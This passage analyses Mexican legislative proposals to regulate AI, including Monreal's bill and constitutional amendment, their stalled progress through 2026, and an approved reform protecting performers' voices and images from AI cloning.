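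Loyola Vera argued in 2023 that Congress needs no amendment to legislate on AI, because section XVII already lets it legislate on information technologies. In his view, AI is an information technology because it uses algorithms and mathematical models to process large amounts of data and make decisions. He relied on a memorandum about his proposal by two analysts at the Fundación Miguel Estrada Iturbide.

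Monreal defines information technology more narrowly, excluding the analysis of information. Under that definition, a spreadsheet would not count as information technology. Few people would accept that, so Loyola Vera has the better argument on this point.

But Monreal's conclusion does not depend entirely on that definition. AI laws often regulate what people do with the technology, such as diagnosing patients, marking exams or policing a city, and some of these activities are the responsibility of states and municipalities. A power over information technology does not obviously let Congress tell a city police force how to work. Section XXXII, which the Cámara de Diputados quotes in its file on Monreal's amendment, lets Congress pass any law needed to carry out its other powers, but it applies only where such a power already exists.

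The case for an amendment is therefore stronger for a general law. The Constitution usually has an explicit clause when Congress is meant to divide duties among levels of government. Section XXIX-Z, for example, provides for a general law that sets principles on civic justice for each level of government. There is no such clause for AI. The Senate commission wants a general law of this kind. According to *From Data to Principles* (Garduño, 2025), Zapata said it would distribute powers among the federal government, the states and the municipalities. Vocero reported that the commission's work plan included a study of the constitutional route to such a law.

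Monreal's wording fits this purpose less well than Nuevo León's, because his proposal mentions a general law only in a transitional article. A state could argue that the new words made AI a purely federal matter and put its own AI law at risk. Congress could answer that the transitional article shows it meant to share the power, but adding a phrase to section XVII would avoid the argument.

The titles of the bills do not settle the matter either. Guerra Mena calls hers a general law, but the only public administration it covers is the federal one. Ruiz Ruiz proposes a "national" law for the whole country. Neither explains in her introduction which section of Article 73 would support her bill.

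Jiménez also cites a Supreme Court ruling, Direct Amparo 6/2025, which observed that no Mexican instrument answers questions such as the use of protected works to train AI. That observation supports passing a law but does not show that Congress needs a new power to pass one, and Congress already legislates on copyright.

Much of the 2024 bill could therefore probably survive without an amendment. Its rules for companies that sell AI systems could rest on Congress's powers over commerce and information technology, and its rules for federal agencies are hard to dispute. The ban on biometric identification would be most vulnerable if a state or city police force challenged it. If Congress first passed Monreal's amendment, the bill would have a firmer basis, but he would have to rewrite it as a general law and decide what the states and municipalities should do.

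## What happened to the proposals in Congress?

Neither of Monreal's proposals had become law by early December 2026. The 2024 bill stalled in the Senate, and the 2025 amendment was apparently still with the Constitutional Affairs Committee. In July 2026 Monreal announced that AI regulation would be a priority for the autumn, but in December President Sheinbaum said that forums on the subject would begin in 2027.

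### What did the committees do?

The Senate had little time to consider the 2024 bill. Monreal presented it on 27 February 2024, nine weeks before the ordinary session ended on 30 April, and those weeks coincided with the campaign for the June elections. The senators' term ended in August, and Monreal moved to the Chamber of Deputies. There is no public record of a committee drafting a dictamen (committee report) on the bill. The next Senate could have revived it, but the abolition of the IFT soon left the bill without a regulator, and the Senate's AI commission prepared its own law.

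According to the Cámara de Diputados, the 2025 amendment was sent only to the Constitutional Affairs Committee, on 19 February 2025, the day Monreal presented it. That should have made it easier to handle, since no second committee had to agree. The committee has since received at least seven other initiatives on AI and the Constitution, including the one from Nuevo León's Congress that the Cámara de Diputados referred to it in March 2026. It could have merged them in a single dictamen, but there is no record that it did.

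Morena's own leaders confirmed that the proposals had stalled by the summer of 2026. Díaz (2026), in *Ricardo Monreal llama a acelerar la regulación de la inteligencia artificial*, reported that Monreal admitted on 28 July that none of the AI initiatives had advanced, including one of his own. He did not specify which of his two he meant, but nine days later Gabriela Jiménez complained that no AI bill since 2023 had advanced, which covers both. No dictamen came to light in the autumn, so the amendment was very probably still pending in early December, more than 21 months after its referral.

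### From a priority to a forum

Sheinbaum took up the subject before Monreal made it a priority. On 19 June 2026 she called for a broad conversation about AI and digital platforms to define the roles of the state and society, according to El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum plantea discutir el uso de inteligencia artificial y regulación de plataformas* (2026). Six days later, La Verdad's *Morena impulsa ley de IA* (2026) reported Jiménez's announcement that the Chamber was promoting an AI law that would protect users and punish abuses without holding back the technology.

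In July Sheinbaum opened a series of debates, but mainly about children and social networks. *Inician foros sobre regulación de redes e IA* (Uribe, 2026) reported that AI and attention-seeking algorithms would be part of the discussion. The government would then send Congress a proposal, and Congress would hold its own forums. Sheinbaum said she did not want to write the president's opinion into law.

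On 21 July, Monreal announced that AI regulation would be a priority for the next ordinary session, which began in September. He said it could not be put off, and wanted a legal framework that protected rights and encouraged innovation. Vázquez (2026) reported this in *Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa*, based on an article on Monreal's website.

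A week later Monreal was more impatient. During a controversy over undergraduate admissions at UNAM, the national university, he told a press conference that Mexico was late and should already be legislating on AI and platforms. As president of the Jucopo, he was better placed than almost anyone to shorten the delay. According to Díaz, he thought the debate could take place in September.

Other Morena deputies were promoting their own proposals. Claudia Rivera Vivanco welcomed Sheinbaum's call for a debate and urged her party's group to start work on a dictamen (committee report) for an AI bill she had presented a few weeks earlier, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. On 6 August Jiménez presented her constitutional amendment to the Permanent Commission, which sits while Congress is in recess. She argued that Mexico could be the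 first country to mention AI in its constitution, Navarrete Lezama (2026) reported in *Proponen facultar a Congreso para legislar en materia de IA*.

Her amendment, like Monreal's, changes section XVII of Article 73, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). To move quickly, the group could have pressed the committee for a dictamen on his text, which had been there for almost 18 months. Her initiative suggests that Morena was not relying on his, though she may simply have preferred her own wording.

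By then the 2027 elections were complicating matters. On 10 August Sheinbaum said it was up to the National Electoral Institute, which organises elections, to issue guidelines on AI in campaigns. El Sur Acapulco's *Corresponde a INE regular sobre IA en campañas, dice Sheinbaum* (2026) quoted her as saying that the first version of her electoral reform had included a rule on AI, but Congress had not approved it.

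On 14 September she called the regulation of social networks and AI a pending discussion, and said that because of the electoral process she did not know whether it was still possible. She was particularly concerned about paid political campaigning on platforms (Gómez, 2026, *Regulación de redes sociales e inteligencia artificial, discusión pendiente*). Her doubt makes sense for campaign rules, because the Constitution forbids fundamental changes to electoral law once an electoral process is under way, and this one began in September. But this restriction would not stop Congress from regulating AI in hospitals or banks, or from passing Monreal's amendment.

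The same day, La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that a parliamentary group would support Sheinbaum's call and act once "the constitutional reform" had passed. The report's summary doesn't name the speaker, who was probably a Morena leader, perhaps Monreal or Jiménez. It doesn't name the reform either. This was probably a change to Article 73, but it could also have been an electoral reform, since the headline refers to AI in politics. The report is therefore weak evidence that deputies were waiting for Monreal's amendment in particular.

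On 15 September, Jiménez asked for clear rules, transparency and responsibility in the use of AI in the 2027 campaigns (El Financiero, *Diputada de Morena pide regularizar la IA de cara a las elecciones*, 2026). On 24 September, Sheinbaum again called for a debate, this time with experts and citizens, and opposed banning AI (Uribe, *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*, 2026).

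In mid-November Congress still aimed to regulate AI by the end of the year. On 3 December, Sheinbaum called regulation "indispensable" and announced that forums with specialists and legislators would begin in 2027. *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (Gutierrez, 2026) presented this as the start of a debate, while Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) called it a postponement. Zócalo's description is fairer, since Sheinbaum had been calling for this discussion since June.

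The forums will cover AI in education, business and public services, as well as data centres. Castillo Vázquez (2026), in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*, quoted Sheinbaum as saying that the country needed to discuss AI regulation to avoid making a mistake, but also had to avoid being left vulnerable. Her remarks were similar to López-Portillo's warning against haste two weeks earlier. Sheinbaum did not mention Monreal's proposals in the quoted remarks.

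### The AI measure that did advance

In April 2026 the Chamber of Deputies approved a reform of copyright and labour law that protects performers against the use of AI to copy their voices and images. Monreal did not propose the reform, but he defended it as the leader of Morena's deputies.

According to El Cronista, anyone who uses AI in dubbing, acting or other performances must have the performer's express consent and agree on payment. The change to the Federal Labour Law requires contracts to set out the conditions, scope and pay for digital uses of a voice or image. Companies that break the rules could face disputes in the labour courts. The change to the Federal Copyright Law expressly protects the voice alongside the image. It also lets performers withdraw consent in certain justified cases, though they may be liable for the consequences.

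The reform prohibits simulations or clones that replace a performer's professional work or mislead the public. It allows parody and satire as long as they do not amount to impersonation. A comedian could use AI to mock a famous actor's voice, but a studio could not use an AI copy of it to dub a film without hiring the actor or getting consent.

Monreal said the reform would stop others from using performers' images and voices without consent, and would ensure that performers were paid. He stressed that contracts would have to define the terms. This defence of regulation is more specific than his general case for an AI law because it identifies who would benefit and what they could demand. He added that AI had outgrown every field and that legislators were now dealing with its regulation.

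AIMX had objected in March, while the reform was still under discussion. It argued that the consent rules would be hard to apply, because companies might need specific, prior and repeated permission for different uses. According to El Cronista, AIMX was also concerned about the burden on film and television producers, digital advertisers and platforms. It complained that the text did not clearly distinguish misusing AI tools from developing them or making them available, and warned that the reform could affect investment. It asked Congress for talks to improve the text.

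Suppose an advertising agency records an actor once and wants to use AI to produce 40 regional versions of the advertisement. If the contract lists the versions and the fee, one signature may be enough. But if the agency later wants to use the voice in a video game, it would probably have to ask again. This is a real burden for the agency, but it is also the purpose of the reform, since the actor agreed only to the advertisement. AIMX's objection is stronger for a platform that hosts millions of clips and has no contract with the people in them.

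The approved wording seems to address part of AIMX's other complaint. It mainly bans generating a clone that replaces a performer or misleads people, which a company that only sells voice software does not necessarily do. It is unclear whether deputies chose this wording in response to AIMX.

El Cronista gave no vote count. It described the changes as if they already applied, but it reported only the Chamber's approval, and the reform also needed the Senate's. The reform had still got further than either of Monreal's proposals because it had passed one chamber.

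The reform was also easier to pass because legislators did not have to amend the Constitution or agree on a new regulator. Congress already legislates on copyright and labour, and the reform relies on existing courts.

### Why the delay?

Doubts about Congress's power to regulate AI could explain why a general law has not passed, but not why the amendment meant to settle those doubts has also stalled. Morena and its allies can amend the Constitution quickly when they want to. The reform that abolished the IFT was published in the official gazette a month after the Chamber voted for it, and Monreal's amendment changes far less.

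The many duplicate initiatives also do little to explain the delay. They give legislators a reason to compete for credit, and Rivera Vivanco's request for work on her own bill shows that this happened even within Morena. But the committee can merge similar texts, and several of the amendments would add the same two words. The duplicates may be more a result of the delay than a cause of it, because legislators have less reason to propose a new version of something that has already passed.

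The evidence for Sheinbaum's influence over the agenda is stronger. Morena's deputies said they were ready to legislate after she called for a debate, and the timetable slipped from September to 2027 as she expressed doubts and then announced forums. She cannot formally stop a committee from writing a dictamen, but a governing party rarely rushes through a law that its president wants to discuss first. None of the reports describes her asking deputies to hold back Monreal's amendment. It had also been in committee for 16 months when she called for the debate in June 2026, so her timetable explains the delay in 2026 better than the inaction before it.

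Industry pressure is the explanation for the delay with the least evidence. AIMX's objections concerned the copyright and labour reform, which the Chamber passed anyway. According to Castillo Vázquez, Sheinbaum had recently asked a visiting representative of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whether the company had a view on regulation, and he gave one. But she had already been calling for a debate for months, and she did not attribute the delay to the representative.

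The effort to build consensus is a good explanation for the slow progress of a comprehensive law. Even after the Senate commission's long consultation and the talks between the two chambers, the bills differ on who should regulate AI. This explanation is less convincing for the amendment, since members of all six parties in the Chamber have signed some version of it.

However, Monreal's 180-day deadline for a general law may link the two. If his amendment took effect on 1 February 2027, when the next ordinary session begins, the deadline would fall on 31 July, three months after that session ends and eight weeks after the June elections. Legislators who want to hold the forums first therefore have a practical reason to leave the amendment in committee, though none has publicly cited it. They could also remove the deadline and pass the rest of the amendment.
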